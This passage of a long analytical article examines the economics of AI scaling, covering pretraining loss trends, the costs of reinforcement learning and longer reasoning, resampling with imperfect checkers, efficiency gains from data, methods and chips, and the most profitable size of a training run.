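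The explanations lead to different forecasts. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year. If 2026 was a catch-up, that average is a better guide than METR's steeper line. OpenAI would then release a model with a loss of 0.70 in about spring 2028. If the pace of 2026 continues, it would do so by about April 2027. Pachocki leans toward the faster path. He wrote that a similar avalanche of pretraining advances was conceivable as soon as 2027, and that he expected further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, is almost halfway there, but it could still be part of the catch-up.

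### Loss per dollar

Both companies plotted loss against time, but the economic argument is about how loss changes with spending. Suppose two developers each lower their loss from 0.90 to 0.76 in a year. One finds better methods and keeps its training budget at $200 million. The other uses the same methods as before and spends $6 billion on a run 30 times as large. Their published curves would be identical, even though the second developer faced steeply diminishing returns and the first avoided them for that year.

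Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would be much better, but a single point for each model would still mix the effect of a larger run with that of better methods. To separate them, a developer would have to publish losses from one set of methods at several run sizes, to show the effect of more compute, and losses from old and new methods at the same size, to show the effect of the research. Developers almost certainly have both, since they test their methods on small runs before committing to a large one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

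Even then, compute for the final run is only part of the bill. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. A final run costing $200 million would be about 2% of the later figure. Most of the rest went on experiments and unreleased models. Kaplan makes a similar point about Anthropic, where runs of under 10²⁶ operations depend on a great deal of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If a developer spends billions on research to get a lower loss from a modest final run, the cost of progress has moved from training to research and may not have fallen. Measuring that cost would require each company's yearly spending on research compute and staff as well as its losses, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published those spending figures with its loss curve.

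## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning cost

Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and their costs follow different rules. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over every use of the model, but it pays for inference compute again at each use. If training costs T, the model answers n questions, and each answer takes c dollars of computation, the average cost of an answer is

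T/n + c

Suppose training costs $100 million (T) and generating each answer costs one cent (c). Training adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer if the model gives a billion answers, but only one cent if it gives 10 billion. If the model reasons 30 times as long, c rises to 30 cents, and serving more customers does not reduce it. At 10 billion answers, the longer reasoning costs an extra $2.9 billion, or 29 times the cost of training.

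### The o1 chart

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) charts o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, in two panels. Accuracy rises with the compute used for RL in the left panel and with the compute used to answer in the right panel. The dots in each panel lie close to a straight line, which looks like steady progress.

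But the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute instead of adding to it. A straight line then means

accuracy = α + β·log₁₀(compute)

where β is the number of percentage points gained from ten times the compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the axes. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a later version with labels, which confirm that each panel covers a factor of about 100. Over that range accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, so β is 30. With more RL it rises only from about 33% to 66%, and Ord treats that slope as half as steep. Getting from 20% to 80% then takes this much compute:

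| Accuracy | Inference compute | RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 22 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 60% | 22 | 460 |
| 70% | 46 | 2,200 |
| 80% | 100 | 10,000 |

Going from 70% to 80% takes more than half of the inference compute needed to reach 80%. The RL column extrapolates from a line that OpenAI measured only in the middle of this range, and small differences in slope change the figures a lot. The column uses a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase, but a rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which would make the last figure about 4,300.

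Spending on RL training and spending on each answer also start from very different amounts. A commenter on *o1*, a technical primer on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but far less on each answer. A 10,000-fold increase in a tiny RL budget may be easier to afford than a hundredfold increase in the cost of every answer.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord notes that researchers also got nearly straight lines on a logarithmic axis by brute force, running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer. The shape of the chart therefore can't show that o1 reasons well. OpenAI's other figures are more helpful. o1 scored 74% with one attempt at each AIME problem, and 93% when a scoring model chose the best of 1,000 attempts. That is about 6 points for each tenfold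 increase in compute, compared with 30 from longer reasoning. The comparison slightly disadvantages repeated attempts, because scores this close to 100% have less room to rise, but the gap is large.

Ord was also unimpressed by early records because they cost so much. In December 2024 OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. Ord estimated that the cost of computation for a given result falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, o3 would become competitive with a person on price in about five years, around 2030.

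### Ord on where the gains come from

Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the improvement in early reasoning models came from longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the older Sonnet that he assumed it started from. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different reasoning lengths to estimate its score with only as many tokens as the older model used. He attributed the difference between that estimate and the older model's score to reinforcement learning, and any further gain to longer reasoning, which in one case was about 30 times as long.

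| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad-style problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This evidence covers one pair of models from one company. Two Epoch AI researchers had used the same data and put the split at about half and half, because they compared the older model with the newer one running with its reasoning switched off. Ord replies that even with reasoning off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one.

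Most of the 28 points on MATH also depended on RL, because the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. RL therefore contributed more than its share in the table suggests. The shares show that customers pay for most of the gain each time they use the model.

Ord also claims that more RL is a very expensive way to improve a model further. He checks the slope in the o1 chart against a later OpenAI chart, where accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that this compute axis cannot mean total training compute, because OpenAI would then have had to train many copies of o1 with badly incomplete pretraining. With ten times o1's RL compute, o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 improved on o3 by about the same factor,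 which fits Ord's pattern if its RL compute was another ten times higher. OpenAI had not published that figure, so this is a weak check.

Ord combines several rough ratios to compare RL with pretraining. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that it takes about 1,000 times the inference compute to match the hundredfold increase in pretraining between GPT generations. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, a jump of one GPT generation takes 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, times the RL compute. Ord calls the estimate an educated guess, and an error in any of the ratios could change it enormously. One reason to expect a large number is that a model learns something from every token in pretraining, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on its answer.

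RL has been a bargain so far because it started small. If RL compute is r times pretraining compute, ten times as much RL multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

A tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost of training by 1.09 if RL starts at 1% of pretraining, 1.8 if it starts at 10%, 5.5 if the two start equal, and 9.2 if RL is already ten times as large. In Ord's illustration, OpenAI went from 1% to 10% between o1 and o3, so it paid 9% more for training and could cut the length of its answers by two thirds. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that RL had already caught up with pretraining in Grok 4. Another millionfold increase from there would require a million data centers with 200,000 chips each, the number used to train Grok 4.

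In late 2025, Ord thought that developers could still increase RL compute by ten or a hundred times before cheap gains ran out. This is largely why he forecast appreciable slowing in 2027 or later. He also warned that METR's time horizons might keep rising anyway, because METR does not try to limit spending on inference. The rapid growth in horizons during 2026 is compatible with his view. A fair test of his forecast would track what models can do at a fixed cost.

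### Turning reasoning into training data

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, but doubts that the added cost per use will last. Developers can shift much of it to training through distillation, which trains a cheaper model on the best of an expensive model's long solutions. Suppose the long reasoning costs $1 per problem and the new model does equally well for 10 cents. Generating a million solutions for training would cost $1 million, which the savings would cover after about 1.1 million uses, excluding the cost of training the new model.

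Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of more inference depend crucially on whether companies use it to serve customers or as part of training.

Epoch AI's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on it. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, o3's cost of $3,000 per puzzle would fall to the human price in three to four and a half years instead of five.

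The estimate may be too high, since distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. It also applies only to a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI agrees that the hardest new tasks often need more steps, which makes them expensive at first. So although customers content with last year's abilities pay less every year, those who always want the newest may not.

Epoch AI also thinks the 10,000-fold figure rests on too little data. In one study of RL methods, a newer algorithm gained more than twice as much accuracy per tenfold increase in compute as an older one, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's. Doubling the gain per tenfold increase halves the number of increases needed from four to two, so the same total gain takes 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000. If OpenAI has made a similar improvement since o3, RL now scales about as well as inference did on the o1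 chart.

### Repeated attempts and imperfect checkers

Turning reasoning into training data works only if the developer can tell good solutions from bad ones. The same requirement limits a simpler way to use inference compute, letting a model retry until its answer passes a check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how much retrying can improve results in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*).

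Researchers gave models short programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and collected at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem and 50 to each MBPP problem. They checked the solutions with the tests that come with the problems, then ran those that passed through a much larger set of hidden tests to find false positives, meaning wrong solutions that had passed. Weaker models produced more of them. If a weak model's passing solutions are correct less often than a strong model's single attempts, the weak model can never match the strong one's accuracy, even with unlimited attempts.

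They then gave each correct answer a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty of between 0 and 8, reasoning that a hidden bug can do more harm than a correct program does good. They treated computation as free. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, and in many other settings it was below ten.

Retrying can do harm even though the model is no worse on its tenth attempt than on its first, because the mix of unsolved problems changes. Suppose 70 problems out of 100 are easy, with a 60% chance of a correct answer on each attempt and a 1% chance of a false positive. The other 30 are hard, with chances of 1% and 3%. A correct answer adds 1 to the total value and a false positive subtracts 2. The first attempt adds about 39, the second 14, the third 5 and the fourth 1. By the fifth, nearly all the easy problems have an answer, and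 further attempts at the hard ones produce more false positives than correct answers, so the total falls from then on.

The limit of about ten attempts does not always apply. For the Code Llama and Command models, false positives rose much more slowly and the best number of attempts was far higher, for reasons Stroebl and colleagues could not identify. They also did not let models revise a solution after it passed, and how heavily to penalize a false positive depends on the use. The ceiling itself applies more generally, because more attempts cannot remove an error that the checker always misses.

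An exact checker removes the ceiling on what a model can gain by generating more answers, but generating them still costs money. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where each contestant may submit 50 programs per problem. The model generated many more, chose 50 using its own tests and a scoring model, and earned 213 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions, the contest's own grading determined which programs counted, and the model earned 362 points, enough for a gold medal.

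*h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, shows that a few problems can account for much of the cost. A computer can fully check a formal proof, so one successful attempt is enough, however many others fail. On one of two university competition problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only one of eight attempts. Together, the two problems would have cost about $5,800 if every attempt had stopped once the cheapest successful one finished. That is nearly half the estimated cost of the whole benchmark, which has 672 problems at an average of $17.86 each.

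### The price of a solved problem in 2026

For well-defined problems, the leading models have become cheap. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The agents could search the web and write programs. These results are from October 2026:

| Agent's model | Solved | Cost per solved problem | Output tokens per problem |
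|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.37 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $5.23 | 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $2.79 | 115,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $1.39 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $14.84 | 194,000 |

(GLM's cost is at list prices. On a subscription, it came to much less.)

The best agent wrote the least, so greater ability need not come with longer answers. The comparison does not show what more reasoning would do for any single model, because Gemini ran at its highest available reasoning setting and the others ran at their maximum. Astra solved every problem DeepSeek solved and 22 more for an extra $79, or about $3.60 per additional problem, which is far less than a physicist earns in a day. Chandra and colleagues expect more advanced problems to need greater resources, and someone still has to choose the problem and state it precisely.

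List prices per token don't show what it costs to finish a piece of work. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the $4 and $20 charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks, Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol, so a task cost about the same, and the results were slightly better. On a broader index, Astra scored the same as Sol at a higher cost. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) announced in July that the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, had fallen by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. An output token from Astra therefore cost about 42 times as much as one from Luna.

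The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In the same post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a model must work out for itself, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth as many output tokens after OpenAI changed two settings. The first kept the model's reasoning from step to step. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the second condensed old parts of the conversation, whereas the standard software deleted the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. Under the original settings, the model had used some of its output tokens to work out again what it had already known.

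The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* notes that OpenAI did not use the official test environment. In September, though, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, found a similar effect with a newer model. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard software, and 99.9% for $19,000 with software that keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. A company can remove this kind of waste only once, but until it does, a curve of score against compute makes returns look worse than they are.

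### How costs rise with task length

The cost of a task can grow faster than its length, partly because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent reads about 5 million tokens in a task of 100 steps and 500 million in one of 1,000 steps. Even with Astra's 90% discount for text it has recently processed, the reading costs about $5 in the shorter task and $500 in the longer one. If the agent condenses old text so that it never rereads more than 100,000 tokens at a time, the reading in the longer task costs less than $100.

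Failed attempts also add to the cost. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Ord's version of the formula, in which every step has the same chance of failure. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 6% of four-hour tasks, so it would need an average of two attempts at a one-hour task and 16 at a four-hour task. Each attempt at the four-hour task also takes four times as long, so the task costs 32 times as much. METR's results do not follow this formula closely, and retrying requires a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. But the calculation shows how quickly costs can fall as models improve. Once the agent can complete half of all four-hour tasks, it needs an average of two attempts at each instead of 16.

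In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated the hourly cost of AI agents from a METR chart of time horizon against spending. He divided the spending needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon, which gave a rate he could compare with a software engineer's $120 an hour. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40. Rates rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much in total. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially with time horizons, although he suspected that METR had overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models.

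A more serious problem with the method is that METR's chart shows the most an agent may spend on any one task, and most tasks take far less. A two-hour horizon depends partly on successes at much longer tasks, so the limit has to be high enough to cover those, and dividing it by two hours overstates what a two-hour task costs. Based on list prices and METR's records of individual attempts, successful attempts at tasks near a model's horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend from one leading model to the next. That figure leaves out failed attempts and probably favors tasks that happened to be cheap. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be well below a programmer's wage, so the main obstacle at these task lengths is whether the agent succeeds, not what it costs to run.

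## Whether better methods, data and chips offset rising costs

A developer facing diminishing returns can spend more or get more out of each dollar. Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that scaling will continue only if efficiency keeps doubling. Whether efficiency is rising fast enough depends heavily on the exponent in the scaling law, and some measured efficiency gains depend on scaling itself.

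### How fast efficiency must rise

Lu separates the work that a scaling law counts from the resources needed to do it. "Logical compute" is the number of operations that a plain reference version of the model would need, with every parameter active for every token and every number stored at the same precision. The energy needed to deliver it is power (P) multiplied by time (T):

PT = C / E

Here C is logical compute and E is efficiency, in operations per joule. Better chips raise E, and so does software that keeps the chips busy. Developers can also raise it by storing numbers with fewer digits or by using only part of the model for each token. These changes lower the cost of reaching a given loss without changing the loss curve itself.

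Suppose a developer wants to cut its reducible loss by 10% every year without raising its training budget. If b is the exponent of the scaling law, each year's run needs 0.9^(−1/b) times as much compute as the last, so efficiency must grow by the same factor. Lu uses an exponent of 0.063 as an illustration, but Lu's formula for deriving the exponent gives about 0.154 with the Chinchilla values. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an exponent of 0.093 from experiments that used different data and a different tokenizer from Chinchilla's.

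| Exponent | Efficiency growth needed each year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | 5.3-fold | 5 months |
| 0.093 | 3.1-fold | 7 months |
| 0.155 | 2.0-fold | 12 months |

By the estimates in the first section, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year, and better methods may triple what each operation achieves. The combined gain is a little over fourfold, which meets the compute requirement under the two larger exponents but not under Lu's. The requirement is harder to meet if the developer wants to reduce the loss by equal amounts instead of equal percentages. With an exponent of 0.155, lowering the reducible loss from 1.0 to 0.9 takes twice the compute, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 takes 3.2 times. Because this multiple keeps rising as the loss falls, no constant rate of doubling can sustain equal reductions indefinitely.

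Lu cites very different rates of improvement. The compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, which means it halved about every three months. Lu acknowledges that these figures are not directly comparable, because the first is about training and the second is about use.

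Efficiency gains matter most once budgets stop growing. Past progress did not strictly require them, because training budgets have grown 3.5-fold a year, much faster than computation per dollar, and Lu accepts that larger clusters can provide part of the progress. Even with a constant supply of energy, progress would not stop completely without efficiency gains, because Lu's formula adds up the compute delivered over the years. After ten years, reducible loss would be 14% lower with no efficiency gains and 25% lower if efficiency doubled every two years.

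### Better data and better model designs

Lu's efficiency term leaves out training data quality, which may have mattered more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not compare loss because the models had learned from different kinds of text.

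At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and six years of better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements worked mostly independently, as adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Including the falling price of computation, a dollar would achieve about 2.6 times as much each year as the year before, which meets the requirement in the table only for the largest exponent.

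These runs were tiny, though. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 million times as many. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations would train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset of web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, held about 9 billion tokens, more than such a run would use. The experiment therefore mainly measures the benefit of better text and provides little evidence about the benefit of more text.

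Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out good text, while a large one has room for both. Strict filtering can harm a large run by leaving so little text that the run has to repeat it dozens of times, in which case a larger dataset of lower average quality works better. Frontier developers need especially large datasets because they train on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends, to make their models cheaper to run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison of datasets in larger runs, of 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. Most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the researchers who ran the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

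The figure of 3.7 for model recipes, by contrast, is probably too low. Many design changes make large runs possible, for example by keeping the training algorithm's adjustments from growing out of control or by reducing the memory that long texts take up. Small runs would have worked without these changes, so they show almost no gain from them.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some changes save a larger share of the compute in a larger run. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with an old method and as C^(−b) with a new one, where b is larger than a. The compute needed with the old method, divided by the compute needed with the new one, then grows in proportion to

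C^(b/a − 1)

With a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, the power is 0.25, so a run with 10,000 times the compute gets ten times the efficiency gain. If compute grows fivefold a year, measured efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 a year without any new inventions. When compute stops growing, this improvement stops too. A developer keeps the gain at its current scale but loses part of it if it has to go back to smaller runs.

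In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. A modern Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy loss target and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between model size and data in the Chinchilla proportions cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all the changes that help equally at every scale together cut it by a factor of only 2.6.

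The result is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. But when the researchers raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

A bigger difficulty, which the researchers raise themselves, is that the measured improvement depends on the baseline. They consider a series of ever larger Transformers that activate only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two at every size. Frontier developers already use Transformers, so the growing advantage over LSTMs does not help them. Nearly all the later changes the researchers tested gave the same gain at every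 scale, so a halt in scaling would not reduce those gains.

A halt could do more damage by making the next large improvement harder to find. A design with a better scaling exponent may look no better than the existing one in a small test, or even worse, so a company that could not afford large tests might reject it.

### Small models that overtake larger ones

Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks developers have put too much faith in size. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better, because some proposed rules would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly.

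The main evidence is that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) cites two of Hooker's examples: Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also found the same systematic trend in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models.

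The reduction in compute is smaller than the parameter counts suggest, however. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but it trained on 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the formula C = 6ND, training took about 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so Llama used about a fifth of the compute. That is still a large improvement for models released seven months apart, though Falcon's training may have been inefficient.

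The comparisons also set new small models against old large ones. This shows that methods and data have improved, but a developer choosing a model size today needs to compare models built with the same methods. For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was clearly better than the 8-billion version. Hooker's evidence is stronger against a company's hope that one very expensive training run will keep it ahead for years.

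### The supply and price of text

Filtering can only select from text that exists. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (range: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to start using all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Patel and Han say current models can take in hundreds of trillions of tokens, which suggests that the largest datasets may already be close to the limit. But such totals can include repeated or synthetic text, so they do not show how much human text is left.

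New human writing is too expensive to replace the web as a source of training data. Gwern Branwen has suggested paying graduate students $20 an hour to write. At 500 words, or about 670 tokens, an hour, each token would cost 3 cents. A trillion tokens would cost $30 billion, and a dataset the size of Llama 3's would cost $450 billion. Buying and scanning used books costs far less, but using pirated copies can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 pirated books to settle a copyright infringement lawsuit, which comes to 2.3 cents per token if a typical book has 130,000 tokens.

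Synthetic text costs almost nothing by comparison. At the July 2026 price of GPT-5.6 Luna, $1.20 per million output tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $1.2 million. Checking the text would add to the cost, but the main uncertainty is how much a model can learn from it. Patel and Han, who did not test this, warn that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data helped only a little, because better data has been the main source of that progress. They have no particular reason to expect so small a benefit. Pretraining losses at OpenAI and Anthropic were still falling in late 2026, so a shortage of text had not stopped progress there.

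Commissioned text can still be worthwhile in small amounts. A billion tokens of expert solutions to engineering problems, at ten times the students' rate per token, would cost $300 million. A frontier developer could afford that if the model learned a skill from the data that customers would pay for.

### More chips and better chips

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, expects hardware to stop offsetting the cost of scaling. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that graphics processors, the main chips for AI, are close to their limits. He attributes much of their recent improvement to changes that designers can make only once. For example, storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 can double the number of operations per second, and going from 8 to 4 can double it again, but that leaves few bits to remove.

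*The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 episode of The MAD Podcast, emphasizes the time spent moving data between memory and processor. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, and a chip can read 3.5 trillion bytes a second from memory. If the chip must read every parameter once to generate each token, each token takes at least a fiftieth of a second. A single user therefore gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply. Many users served at once can share each reading of the parameters, but the data for each user's conversation also takes up memory.

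Dan Fu, who debated Dettmers on the podcast, replies that developers leave much of the performance of existing chips unused. Fu works for Together AI, which sells computing services, and the company's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his view that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold improvement. Better use of existing chips can provide only part of that improvement. If a training run uses 40% of a chip's peak speed, perfect software would make it 2.5 times as fast, and any further speedup on the same chip would require changing the calculation.

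Sales figures seem at first to contradict Dettmers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

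But most of this growth could come from building more chips, which would not contradict Dettmers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter as in its second. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was only about 1.2 times as powerful. OpenAI's growth looks similar over a longer period. Its data center power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. More electricity and equipment therefore account for a threefold increase each year, and better hardware for a factor of about 1.3.

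Better chips reduce the cost of a training run, whereas a larger supply of chips only allows larger runs for those who can pay. The savings from a better chip shrink if the manufacturer charges more for it. A chip that is twice as fast and twice as expensive has the same hardware cost per operation, though it may save electricity and space.

The evidence on inference is less favorable to Dettmers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. The two figures differ because the index of agent capacity, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026), also counts memory and communication between chips. Capacity per unit of computing power therefore rose about 1.8-fold, which suggests that the newest systems have improved most at moving data, the part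 Dettmers considers the bottleneck. One year is too short to tell whether this will continue, since the gain may come from a single generation of hardware and Dettmers could be right about later ones.

Customers may not see these savings. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from about 21,000 list prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 52% a year over 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI reports much faster declines, from ninefold to 900-fold a year, in the price of reaching a fixed level of performance, perhaps because it follows the cheapest model at each level while Zhu's index covers the whole market. The 52% estimate is also uncertain. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the models' ranking barely changed, but the estimated rate of decline shifted enough to turn 52% into about 21% or 70%,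 depending on the direction of the shift.

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than the price per token fell. Buyers may have received better work for the same money, but a company that only wanted the same task done saved no money that it could spend on more AI.

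## When a larger training run stops being profitable

Efficiency gains lower the price of capability, but a developer still has to decide how much capability to pay for. To maximize profit, a firm should enlarge a training run until the last dollar it spends adds one dollar of discounted profit. Discounting reduces the value of future profit because investors could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. The most profitable size depends on how profit rises with capability, which nobody has measured well.

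### The best budget in a simple case

As an illustration, suppose a $10 million run produces a model that earns nothing. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds $10 billion to the discounted profit that the model earns before its training cost. If S is the spending and k is the gain per tenfold increase, net profit is

k·log₁₀(S / $10 million) − S

The next dollar adds k/(S·ln 10) dollars of profit before training cost. This equals one dollar when

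S = k / ln 10

or about $4.3 billion when k is $10 billion.

| Spending | Profit before training cost | Net profit | Return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 billion | $19 billion | $4.34 |
| $4.3 billion | $26.4 billion | $22 billion | $1.00 |
| $10 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | $0.43 |
| $100 billion | $40 billion | −$60 billion | $0.04 |

A $10 billion run earns three times its cost, but the last dollar spent on it earns only 43 cents. This difference matters for a common defense of AI companies' losses. According to *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Dario Amodei treats each model as a separate business, which works if each one returns about twice its training cost. A ratio of two at one size is an average, so it doesn't show what the last dollar earned. But if the ratio stayed at two while runs grew tenfold, each extra dollar would also return two dollars,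 and the developer should keep scaling up.

If better chips and methods make each training dollar go three times as far, profit rises by k·log₁₀(3), or $4.8 billion, whatever the budget. An extra dollar of spending still brings in as much as before, so the most profitable budget is still $4.3 billion. The developer gets a better model and more profit, but only a larger k, for example from more customers, would justify spending more on training. For training costs to grow 3.5-fold a year, k must grow at the same rate.

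The result changes if profit follows a power law. Let profit before training cost be A·(eS)^p, where e is efficiency, A is a constant and p is between 0 and 1. The best budget is then proportional to e^(p/(1−p)), so it rises with efficiency. The first section's trends in hardware and methods make a dollar go about 4.3 times as far each year, which changes the best budget as follows:

| Profit before training cost | Best budget after one year |
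|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to the fall in pretraining loss (exponent 0.155) | 0.8 times as large |
| Rises with the logarithm of effective compute | Unchanged |
| Power law, p = 0.25 | 1.6 times as large |
| Power law, p = 0.46 | 3.5 times as large |
| Power law, p = 0.75 | 80 times as large |

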